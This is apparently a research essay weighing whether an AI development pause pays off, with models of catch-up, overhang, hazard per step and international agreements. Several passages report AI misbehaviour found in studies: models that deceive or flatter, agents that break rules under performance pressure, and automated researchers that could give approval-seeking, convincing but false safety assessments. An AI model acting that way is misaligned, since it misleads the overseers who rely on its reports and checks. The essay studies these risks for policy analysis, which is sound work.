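The third row is Christiano's own example. In the last two rows, developers make up all the lost progress, so powerful AI arrives on its original date and the slowdown only adds a year now and removes one later. That helps only if the earlier year is worth more than the later one.

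The w in the rule is the average value of the months that developers make up, and many of those months come soon after the pause. In the simple model with research input doubling yearly, a one-year pause delays a milestone due in month 36 by only two months. Developers make up the other ten: 5.0 over what would have been the first year's progress, 3.2 over the second year's and 1.8 over the third year's. Suppose time is worth twice as much in the second year as in the first, and four times as much in the third. The ten months are then worth, on average, 1.9 times as much as first-year months, and the gain is −0.55. Using w = 4 for all ten would give −2.3.

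The rule also leaves out the harm from waiting, since powerful AI might cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), put the average person's risk of dying at 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. On these figures, he thought another year of delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Recovery raises this threshold. If r is one half and w is 1.5, a one-year slowdown keeps a quarter of its safety benefit but half of its harm, so a year of slowdown now has to reduce the risk by twice as much to be worth it.

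### Why later time may be worth more

Christiano expected safety research to become far more useful as dangerous AI came closer. In 2023, researchers couldn't study the systems they feared because nobody had built them. When those systems are closer, researchers can test their methods on similar ones and use better models to help with the work. People also put more money and effort into safety once the risk looks immediate. They invest more in capabilities too, but r already accounts for that.

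He guessed that most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. He added that the average gap was smaller, presumably because a few early projects are worth much more than the rest, so his guess doesn't imply that w is ten. With w at ten, a slowdown would help only if developers later made up less than a tenth of the lost time.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Oxford researcher Toby Ord gave another reason why early research may be worth less. He argued that people preparing for a distant threat are "nearsighted" and may choose the wrong danger or remedy. They may also do work that others would have done anyway or that later tools would make easy. Ord thought specific research done early could well be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

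Carlsmith argues that extra time is worth more late, when more labour is available for safety research. Human safety researchers are few and slow, so they may need a very long pause if the problem is hard and they have to solve it alone. AI systems could do much more of the work in a few years, but only if they are already capable enough.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also favours pausing late, though it considers only the interests of people alive today. Under many of its assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AI of roughly human ability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

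### Why early time may be worth more

Ord's 2014 essay also covers preparations that take years, however much money people spend on them. Training makes a person more useful for the rest of a career, and people who join a movement can recruit others. He thought an early hour of recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of work later, and that labour used for growth or for finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much early on.

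Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) lists other projects that pay off only after some years, including foundational research, doctorates, new organisations and new research fields. AI governance was one such field. Ord didn't know what the term meant when he met one of its founders ten years earlier, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Treaties also take years to pay off, because governments have to negotiate them, ratify them and build the means to check compliance.

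Still, most of these projects need a long stretch of time, and extra months help as much late as early. Suppose a student starts a five-year doctorate today and powerful AI is due in month 56. A net delay of six months lets the student finish before it arrives, whether the extra months come at the beginning or the end. For work like this, w is 1 and the gain equals the net delay.

Time gained early is worth more than time gained late when something has to be ready by an early point. If a law on AI research must be in force before AI can do most of that research, time gained after that point comes too late. Suppose AI would otherwise reach that point in month 12. In the simple model with yearly doubling, a one-year pause delays it to month 19. Legislators get seven more months, and faster progress afterward doesn't reduce that gain.

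Ord was least sure about how much time such sequences of steps need. The business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. If safety work is similar, most of it would fit into the time remaining unless powerful AI is very close. The need to do steps in sequence is therefore a stronger reason to slow down now for people who expect powerful AI soon.

### What present models can do for safety research

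In 2023, the idea that better models would speed up safety research was mostly a forecast. By 2026, several groups had tested it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study of how a weak model can train a stronger one, which is a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

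That result came from small open models. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026), the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

A larger test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattering the user. They also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for fixing the same faults. The researchers covered seven of the ten, and the agents found a better fix for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

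The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods per fault and keep the best score, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, the study is good evidence that current models can do useful safety work when somebody has already defined the fault and a way to measure it.

Defining the fault may now be the harder part. Anthropic concluded in the technical report on its own study that the bottleneck was moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined one such task, creating benchmarks, and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues had already chosen the benchmarks.

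Suppose a safety project needs twelve months of measurable work and then twelve months of human judgment. If later models do the first part ten times as fast and leave the second unchanged, the project takes 13.2 months instead of 24. A later year is then worth about 1.8 present years (w = 1.8) rather than ten. For w to be much higher, models also have to help with the judgment, or many more people have to join the work.

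Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that models can safely take over research judgment soon. They are concerned about research that has no clear test of success and where human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train automated researchers to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will be those people are least likely to notice. A late year full of automated research could then produce a convincing but false safety assessment. That makes late time less valuable than the amount of research suggests, and is also a reason to start early on training people to check the work.

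### How well safety results carry over to stronger models

If results from today's models don't hold for stronger ones, work done now loses much of its value and w rises. Chen and colleagues tested this by applying their best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve scores on the same kind of audit, and the two models were close in general ability.

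*aiXamine* (2026) gives some reason to expect results from smaller models to carry over to larger ones. In the model families it compared, safety behaviour improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Beyond that, how developers had trained a model for safety mattered more than its size.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether AI agents break rules when under pressure to meet performance targets. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the larger model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had been safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had failed, and did worse in only 1.2%.

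Chen and colleagues applied the same training method to each larger model, while the agent benchmark compared finished models. A training method developed today may therefore stay useful, even though a safety measurement on today's model reveals little about its successor. The measurement has to be repeated once the successor exists, so that part of the work must be done late.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the jump from models people can test safely to models that could do serious harm if they misbehaved, and none of this covers that jump. They point out that developers can't release a dangerous system to see whether it behaves. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only in work lasting several days. Each experiment would then take much longer than their half-hour training runs, and safety research could fall behind capabilities even with many automated researchers.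 In that case w would stay above 1, but more time near the end would be worth less than you would estimate from the number of researchers alone.

### Where "now" lies

Christiano thought faster AI progress had helped until about GPT-3 in 2020 and had done harm since. He thought that if GPT-3 had arrived in 2010, the world would have had longer to respond to the risk and would have done more good safety research. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but placed it at about GPT-2.

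If developers recover half of a delay, speeding up AI helps as long as w is above 2. Christiano's turning point therefore implies that in about 2020 a later year stopped being worth two present ones. This is hard to reconcile with his view that most safety work in 2023 was worth less than a tenth of later work, unless the rest of that year's work was very valuable. He saw this problem himself, and thought it fairly likely that he would one day say good safety work had begun only after 2023 and that faster progress that year had helped.

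Events since then support that later judgment, at least for technical research. The agents that found the training methods in 2026 depended on models that nobody had in 2023. But people who started training as researchers in 2023 are now experienced, so that year was still valuable.

A year that starts in December 2026 could be very different. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that an automated AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

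If they are right that the danger is close, there may be little late time left to save a pause for. In the simple model with yearly doubling, developers recover 42% of a one-year pause by a milestone that was due in month 12. The pause then does harm only if the later months lost to this catch-up are worth more than 2.4 times as much as present ones. That is possible, since a month with automated researchers could be worth several months today. But if the danger is close, present months already have most of what makes late months valuable, including capable models and a risk that looks immediate.

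The forecast could easily change again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, though they later raised this to about 75%. In August, the forecaster who expected an automated researcher soonest gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecast changed in November mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Tadepalli's lower figure for AI's share would probably mean a later date.

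### The sum for longer forecasts

Ord expects powerful AI much later. In *Broad Timelines*, his median year is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause an explosion of progress. That was before METR's estimate, but his range is wide enough to allow for one surprising piece of evidence.

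The next table applies the simple model to different forecasts, with research input normally doubling every year. It assumes a year is worth 1 until two years before powerful AI was originally due and 4 from then on. The 4 is only an example. Each row shows the gain from a one-year pause starting now, measured in early years.

| Powerful AI due | Worth of the paused year | Gain if input keeps growing | Gain if half of that growth continues |
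|---|---|---|---|
| month 12 | 4 | +2.3 | +3.1 |
| month 24 | 4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| month 36 | 1 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| month 60 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| mid-2038 | 1 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

People who expect powerful AI in about three years have the strongest reason to object to a pause now. On their timeline, the pause adds a year of little value, and developers then make up much of the delay during the valuable period that follows. For people who expect powerful AI in 2038, the pause has almost no effect if research input keeps growing, because developers catch up long before the valuable years begin. If only half of that growth continues, the pause adds half a year of early time.

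Someone unsure of the date has to weigh these cases by their probability. If the only two possibilities are month 12 and month 60, and input keeps growing, a one-in-eight chance of the early date is enough for the pause to break even. If the later possibility is month 36 instead, the early date needs a chance of about one in three. Any figure in Lifland and colleagues' range meets both thresholds. Ord puts only about a 10% chance on the next three years, and for most of the later dates he considers likely, the pause would make little difference either way.

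The figures for distant dates depend on developers using their extra resources soon after the pause. If they instead left the chips and money unused until shortly before powerful AI was expected, the months lost would be the most valuable ones. With full recovery and w = 4, the gain for the 2038 forecast would fall from zero to −3.

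## Whether catching up quickly adds danger

Rapid progress after a pause might do harm beyond shortening the most useful months for safety research. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, argued in 2023 that this rapid progress could make a catastrophe more likely. Developers make AI safe largely by watching how a model behaves, changing its training and looking again. When AI improves gradually, they can do this at each level of capability and use well-tested models from one generation to help check the next. A sudden jump leaves them little time to notice failures, and the new system may be too capable for them to correct.

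Belrose expected AI to improve gradually unless somebody disrupted its progress, and she thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps. The pauses she considered realistic would stop large training runs but not the development of better chips. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers could use all the extra computing power at once if governments lifted the pause suddenly. Belrose agreed that a gradual exit would be safer but doubted governments would manage one, because countries outside the pause would be catching up.

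Those figures are for very long pauses. In one year, the same trend multiplies chips' computing power per dollar by only about 1.3. After a short pause, most of the extra compute would come from companies installing more chips.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the same danger in a list of ways a pause could backfire. He adds that people would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. He also lists the danger that a pause gives existing AI more time to do harm, which is unrelated to catching up.

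### Danger per month and danger per step

Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard helps to weigh these effects. State hazard is the danger per month of having AI of a given level in the world. Step hazard is the danger of moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Developers who catch up afterwards spend less time at each level, which reduces the state hazard there. Catching up can therefore add danger only if a step is more dangerous when developers take it quickly, or if people learn less about safety between steps.

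Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine the effect of speed for technology in general. In their model, the step hazard per month is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta):

step hazard per month ∝ speed^ζ

The time needed to cover a given stretch of progress is proportional to 1 ÷ speed. Multiplying the two gives the danger of the whole stretch:

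step hazard of the stretch ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

Moving faster increases the total danger only if ζ is above 1. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger each month but halves the number of months, so the total stays the same. Russian roulette works this way, since the risk depends on how many times somebody pulls the trigger, not on the time between pulls. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total danger. If ζ is one half, it reduces the total by about 30%.

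### A pause that achieves nothing for safety

Gan assumes that ζ is 1 and calculates the effect of a pause if safety research achieves nothing. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with state and step hazard contributing equally. If developers pause for 12 months at the start of takeoff while their compute keeps growing, the wait adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because AI at that level is still fairly safe, while crossing the later levels faster subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything about safety.

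In Gan's equations, most of the catching up happens at the lower, safer levels of capability. Just after the pause, developers advance twice as fast as they would have at the same level without it, but by the end of takeoff they are only 1.35 times as fast. They cross the lower half of the capability range in 9.1 months instead of 15.1, and the upper half in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

The pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 12.8 of takeoff. By then, AI has covered about a third of the capability range, and its state hazard is nearly ten times what it was at the start. Keeping AI at that level for a year adds about 0.27 to the cumulative hazard, which is as much as developers can avoid by crossing the remaining levels faster.

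These results depend on judgments. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the equal division between state and step hazard, and assumed that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. If state hazard were the same at every capability level, even a pause at the start would raise the risk, because takeoff would end 5.2 months later.

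The overall level of risk affects the size of the result but not its direction. If the chance of catastrophe without a pause were 10%, an early pause would lower it by 1.2 percentage points, and the turning point would still be month 12.8.

### When people learn from each new model

Gan's result doesn't answer Belrose's main concern. If safety research never achieves anything, having less time for it does no harm. Belrose thought that safety research works when people can study each new model, but makes little progress when they have only old ones. On this view, a pause would add little knowledge, and rapid progress afterwards would leave less time to learn at each later level of capability.

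Other equations in Gan's paper can represent this. In them, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so developers who rush through takeoff have removed less of the hazard when they reach the dangerous levels. The table applies these equations to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, after which developers catch up as fast as they can. Without a pause, the equations give a 75% chance of catastrophe.

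| Safety knowledge gained per month of the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 37% of the usual amount | 75% |
| Half the usual amount | 70% |
| The usual amount | 52% |
| 2.16 times the usual amount | 20% |

If research achieves nothing during the pause but works normally afterwards, Belrose is right that the pause does harm. The pause leaves the risk unchanged if the whole year produces as much safety knowledge as about four and a half months of ordinary research. The increase in the first row is large partly because the scenario starts with a high risk. Belrose put the risk from a technical failure to align AI at only 1–2%, and from there the same pause would add less than one percentage point.

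In the last row, developers shift their compute from capability research to safety research. Gan finds that the risk would be 15% if they then resumed at their old pace instead of catching up. In this model, catching up adds about five percentage points of risk, far less than the pause removes.

Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 as evidence that research stalls without new models. Safety researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, and she thought their largely theoretical work had achieved little. Researchers in a pause starting in late 2026 would have much better material, including models that can do some safety research themselves, as Chen and colleagues found. They would probably learn enough in the first year to pass the break-even point. In a ten-year pause, they might run out of useful things to learn from the same models.

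Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly favour faster technological progress, but they also show how it can do harm. In their example, safety measures improve every year regardless of the state of technology. Civilization has a chance of surviving if technology advances slowly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances fast enough. By the same reasoning, a pause helps if safety research continues while capabilities stand still.

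### If faster steps are more dangerous

Gan notes that the result for the pause without any learning could change if danger rose more than proportionally with speed. The next table shows the recalculated result for different values of ζ, with the risk without a pause kept at 75%.

| ζ | Effect of a 12-month pause on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points lower |
| 1.5 | 1.1 points lower |
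| 1.64 | no change |
| 2 | 2.7 points higher |
| 3 | 10 points higher |

The turning point of 1.64 assumes that state hazard makes up half of the total danger. If it makes up a quarter, the turning point falls to 1.23. With no state hazard, spending less time at each level does not reduce the danger, so any value above 1 makes the pause harmful.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. The best reason to expect a value above 1 is that some checks take a fixed amount of time. Suppose developers need two months to test a model properly and normally train a new one every three months. If they work twice as fast after a pause, they start building on each model before they have finished testing it. If they normally trained a new model once a year, they could double their speed and still finish testing in time. The danger may therefore rise slowly with speed at first and then steeply, rather than as a single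 power of speed.

There are also reasons to expect a lower value. Developers can use the extra chips for testing and safety research as well as capabilities, and automated researchers can do some of the testing and safety research in hours. This helps less with faults that appear only after days of use, or with decisions people have to make.

Governments might also respond to faster progress with stricter safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if policy is optimal and people are already giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration can lower risk even when ζ is above 1. Under common assumptions about how people value extra consumption, the acceleration would raise risk only if ζ were above 2.

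That result probably doesn't apply to the end of an AI pause. It assumes that policy adjusts immediately, but legislators may take longer to act than the whole of takeoff lasts. The model also assumes that one safety measure can cover several risky experiments at no extra cost. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, since one system covers every laboratory, but not of safety equipment, which each laboratory needs separately. Checking AI models is partly like safety equipment, since each new model needs its own tests.

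In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological progress is usually above zero if dangerous technology already exists. This is a good argument against stopping forever but a much weaker one against a year's pause, because developers can still reach any safer technology after they resume.

The value of ζ matters most after a long pause. In Gan's scenario, developers are at most twice as fast after the pause, and much less than twice as fast at the dangerous levels. In Forethought's example of a collapsed US–China agreement, the intelligence explosion takes two weeks instead of a year, which is 26 times as fast. People probably could not check models as well in two weeks as in a year, so the assumption that speed leaves step hazard unchanged is much less plausible in this example.

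### How quickly developers would have to catch up

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that the first-order effect of a pause is the delay itself and that the later speedup from overhang is second-order. Anyone who thinks a pause does net harm therefore has to show that the speedup does more harm than the delay does good. The delay helps most clearly if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause.

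The essay assumes for the sake of argument that researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous level. Even then, a pause reduces their time with those models only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would otherwise have crossed the final stretch to that level. If that stretch would normally take a couple of years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The essay argues that this is unlikely because investment would fall during a pause and many steps have to happen in sequence.

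In Gan's scenario, takeoff takes 11.2 months after the pause instead of 18. Researchers lose 6.8 months of takeoff but gain 12 months before it. They lose less than a month in the upper half of the capability range, mainly because developers would have crossed it quickly even without the pause. For people who expect a fast takeoff even without a pause, a short pause would eliminate little gradual progress. The objection is more serious for those who, like Belrose, expect a gradual takeoff without a pause.

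The essay also cites the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence against a sudden jump, but that evidence could point either way. A shortage shows that developers can't expand as fast as they would like. It also means that a year's worth of extra chips would remove one of their main constraints.

### Pauses that don't end suddenly

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Impacts' post on overhang, replied to Belrose that some pauses never have to end. If governments permanently capped training runs just below the size needed for powerful AI, developers could still reach it through better algorithms and by letting models use more compute when they answer. Because the cap would never lift, a large stock of unused compute would never suddenly become available for training. A permanent cap doesn't guarantee gradual progress, however, since one very good algorithm could make much better use of all the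 chips that had accumulated by then.

Stein-Perlman thought the overhang from a pause would be smaller and less harmful than Belrose did, and he would accept a small one to get a moderate delay. He said he was more pessimistic than Belrose about how hard it is to align AI, but more optimistic that research on current models would help with powerful ones. The rows of the table on learning differ on whether such research would help, so that question matters more to their disagreement than the size of the overhang.

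Governments could also release the accumulated compute gradually, as in Gan's 15% case. But they would have to enforce this limit just when companies have the most to gain from breaking it, and they would face growing pressure to drop it as rivals outside the pause catch up.

Accumulating compute can also weaken an international pause while it is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. Two years later, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips, leaving the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond.

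The countries then need stricter monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. That point comes after 25.5 months if both countries also carry out verified safety research, and after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are only illustrative because they depend on assumed values for what each country gains. Still, the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these periods. If the agreement collapsed partway through, the result could be the sudden restart in Forethought's example, even if both governments had planned a gradual exit.

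A critic of Bostrom's list replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would last until there was broad agreement that AI was safe. Developers would then have much less catching up to do, and a secret project would gain less from waiting. But governments would have to restrict chip production as well as AI research, and the pauses that Belrose considered realistic did not include both restrictions.

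## What this implies for pausing now

As of December 2026, anyone who wants to influence the speed of AI has four broad options. Developers can pause now, or wait to pause until AI is about to become dangerous. They can slow down for several years and return to full speed in stages. Or they can hurry now, so that fewer unused chips and ideas are left for a sudden advance later.

The table compares these courses using the simple model of catching up, with research input doubling every year. It assumes that, without a slowdown, AI would become dangerous in month 24 and surpass human experts at nearly everything in month 36. These dates and the sizes of the measures are only examples.

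| Course | AI becomes dangerous | AI surpasses experts | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| One-year pause now | month 27.9 | month 38.0 | 10.2 months |
| One-year pause from month 24 | month 24 | month 43.0 | 19.0 months |
| Half the usual research for three years, then three quarters | month 33.7 | month 44.0 | 10.3 months |
| Twice the usual research for one year | month 19.0 | month 33.7 | 14.7 months |

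A pause now adds 3.9 months before AI becomes dangerous but shortens the dangerous period that follows by 1.8 months. On safety grounds alone, the pause is worthwhile unless a month in the dangerous period is worth more than about two earlier months.

The same pause two years later adds seven months, all in the dangerous period. The three-year slowdown adds the most time overall, but all of it comes before AI becomes dangerous.

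### Saving the pause for later

In this example, a late pause is clearly better if governments will reliably carry it out. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) writes that people who want to wait until AI reaches human level think that AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens doubts that a pause would be as easy to achieve by then.

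In August, the AI Futures Project gave some reasons for this doubt. A government that plans to wait may change its mind. By the time people agree that AI has reached the chosen level, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. Early limits also set a precedent and give officials practice. *The Closing Window* (2026), a workshop paper, examines which world events and changes in AI development could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. Better algorithms are an obvious candidate, because they let smaller and less visible groups of chips do the same work.

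In the example, a pause now delays the final level by 2.0 months and a late pause delays it by 7.0. Judged only by that delay, a 29% chance of a late pause is as good as a certain pause now. Governments could also pause both times, although an early pause that seemed to achieve nothing might make people less willing to accept another.

### Hurrying now to leave less overhang

Writing for OpenAI in early 2023, Sam Altman argued that the safest combination was "short timelines" and a "slow takeoff", meaning that powerful AI arrives soon but then improves gradually. An early start would leave less of a compute overhang, and he thought it would also make coordination easier.

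In the last row of the table, developers who do twice the usual research for a year reach the dangerous level five months early and the final level 2.3 months early. The dangerous period between the two levels is 2.7 months longer because they enter it with fewer chips than they otherwise would. The extra research helps only if a month in the dangerous period is worth more than about 1.9 months before it.

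The benefit also depends on chips arriving at the usual rate, but impressive AI attracts money, as ChatGPT did. If research input stayed 50% above its old path after the year of hurrying, the dangerous period would shrink back to 12 months and AI would surpass experts in month 29, so people would have lost seven months and gained nothing. Conjecture's warning in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that small early gains have large later effects fits this case much better than it fits plain exponential growth.

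Altman's position has since changed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a Forethought article, lists him with Amodei and Elon Musk among the technology leaders who have called for pacing.

### How a restriction ends

How much of a slowdown developers make up later depends heavily on what happens when a limit is due to end. Suppose again that they do half their usual research for three years. AI then becomes dangerous in month 33.7, shortly before the limit comes up for review.

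| Decision in month 36 | AI surpasses experts | Net delay | Length of the dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit at half | month 46.9 | 10.9 months | 13.2 months |
| Raise it to three quarters | month 44.0 | 8.0 months | 10.3 months |
| End it | month 42.3 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |

Without a slowdown, the dangerous period would have lasted 12 months. Ending the limit at this point therefore shortens the period people most wanted to lengthen. A limit with a fixed expiry date could easily end at such a point, because nobody can know years in advance what AI will be able to do on that date.

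A fixed end date also helps companies prepare, because they can order chips in advance and investors know how long they have to wait. Research input then keeps growing at nearly its usual rate during the pause, so faster progress afterward makes up much of the delay.

After a sudden repeal, the recovery depends on how long investors expected the restriction to last. If they thought it was temporary, they will have kept paying for chips, and companies can use them all at once. If they thought it was permanent, they will have cut back, and developers will have less to restart with. A short restriction therefore causes more delay if investors expected it to last.

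Some developers may evade a restriction and start catching up before it ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could reach the leader's level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, so these times may be too short. But a fixed compute limit would have to be lowered every year to keep the same abilities out of reach, and the developers who evade it may be the least careful.

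Raising a limit in steps gives regulators the most control over the recovery. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust each company's research share accordingly. It would eventually prefer a cap on risk, with independent assessors judging each company. Carlsmith also wants restraint to continue at every new level of AI, with a process for approving the next step once developers can show that it is safe. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race "resumes unaltered."

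Under rules like these, regulators decide how much of the lost time developers may make up. That control is hard to keep while companies own chips they aren't allowed to use for research. It is even harder to keep between rival countries, because judging whether a system is safe may require seeing its developer's secrets. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would show its algorithms to an international body with Chinese staff, or that China would show its own to one with American staff.

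### Keeping an overhang from forming

Governments could also keep unused chips and ideas from accumulating during a pause, so that developers couldn't use them to catch up afterward. They would have to restrict much more than training to do this.

Chips are easier to restrict than algorithmic research. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies with very expensive equipment, and that large data centres are easy to find. Algorithmic research can continue in secret with much less equipment. He thinks one country could probably enforce a ban on such research at home, but that being confident a rival was complying would require surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself."

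A ban on new data centres would directly slow growth in the number of AI chips, so developers would have few extra chips to catch up with when it ended. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critique of an argument against pausing, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed such a ban. But a ban in the United States alone wouldn't stop companies from building data centres elsewhere.

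The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an international deal, so that countries wouldn't have the chips for a very fast takeoff if the deal collapsed. If compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, countries would have to destroy three quarters of their chips after a one-year pause to restart at their old pace.

A less wasteful idea, also from the project, is to refit data centres so that they can only run existing models for users. The chips would still be useful, but they couldn't immediately be used for training. Whether this prevents rapid catch-up depends on how quickly a government could undo the refit.

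### When only the leader slows down

The recovered share compares developers only with their own original schedule, not with their rivals. In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses for a year at the start of takeoff finishes takeoff 5.2 months late. If a rival had been six months behind and kept to its own schedule, the leader would finish less than a month ahead of it.

If the United States halted AI development, China would probably slow down as well, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. This is why the AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up, which is longer than its present lag of 4 to 8 months.

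In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan describes the follower's speed as a + δG. Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap to the leader, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If a stays constant and the leader halts, catching up takes

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The follower takes longer to close the gap than the length of the original lead, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows and it has to do the last part mostly by itself. In Gan's full scenario, the follower's research also speeds up. Copying accounts for 81% of its progress at first, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

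After those 12 months, the lead is gone, but the leader can pull ahead again because it restarts with more chips and, at equal capability, the follower's own research is 13% as fast. Even if the leader waited 36 months while the follower kept going, the leader would still finish takeoff first, in month 39.6. But the follower would have been ahead for much of that time and could have used its position before the leader recovered. The leader would also have made 18 months of normal progress in 3.6 months, which is the kind of rapid catching up that critics of pauses fear.

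A leader can slow down a great deal without being overtaken if it never stops. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs to put only about 0.9% of its compute into capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50% at full speed, though its lead would shrink almost to nothing. If the leader put in 5%, the follower would always need at least 4.5 months to catch up if the leader halted.

The design of the limit matters even more when a rival is racing. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 41% if the leader puts 5% of its compute into capabilities and 25% into safety. But it rises to 87% if the leader delays using new models for research, and to 97% if it caps monthly risk. These two rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, so the less careful follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. A short delay might not have this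 effect, but the result is a reason not to judge a domestic rule only by how much it slows domestic AI.

### The case that the United States can afford it

Parrack argues that the United States has much less to fear from pacing than its short lead suggests. Pacing here means running research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell AI services. In Parrack's view, the country's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and slowing research doesn't use that up.

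Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the American company gave up some of its lead to improve safety and security, it could later match the Chinese company's speed with a fraction of its own chips, or use more of them to move ahead again. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

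Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow progress at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. Slowing down would also leave time to protect models from theft, which could otherwise erase most of the American lead over China overnight.

The point about setbacks could justify a slowdown of weeks or months, but hardly one of a year or more. The argument from compute is stronger, and Gan's result that a small research share is enough to stay ahead supports it. The compute argument doesn't include an estimate of how much lost progress would be made up later, but it depends on such recovery, since the American reserve of chips is useful only if companies can turn it into faster research when they need to. Parrack considers three things that could weaken the argument: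 China might pool its companies' chips when the United States can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

### A mutual pause

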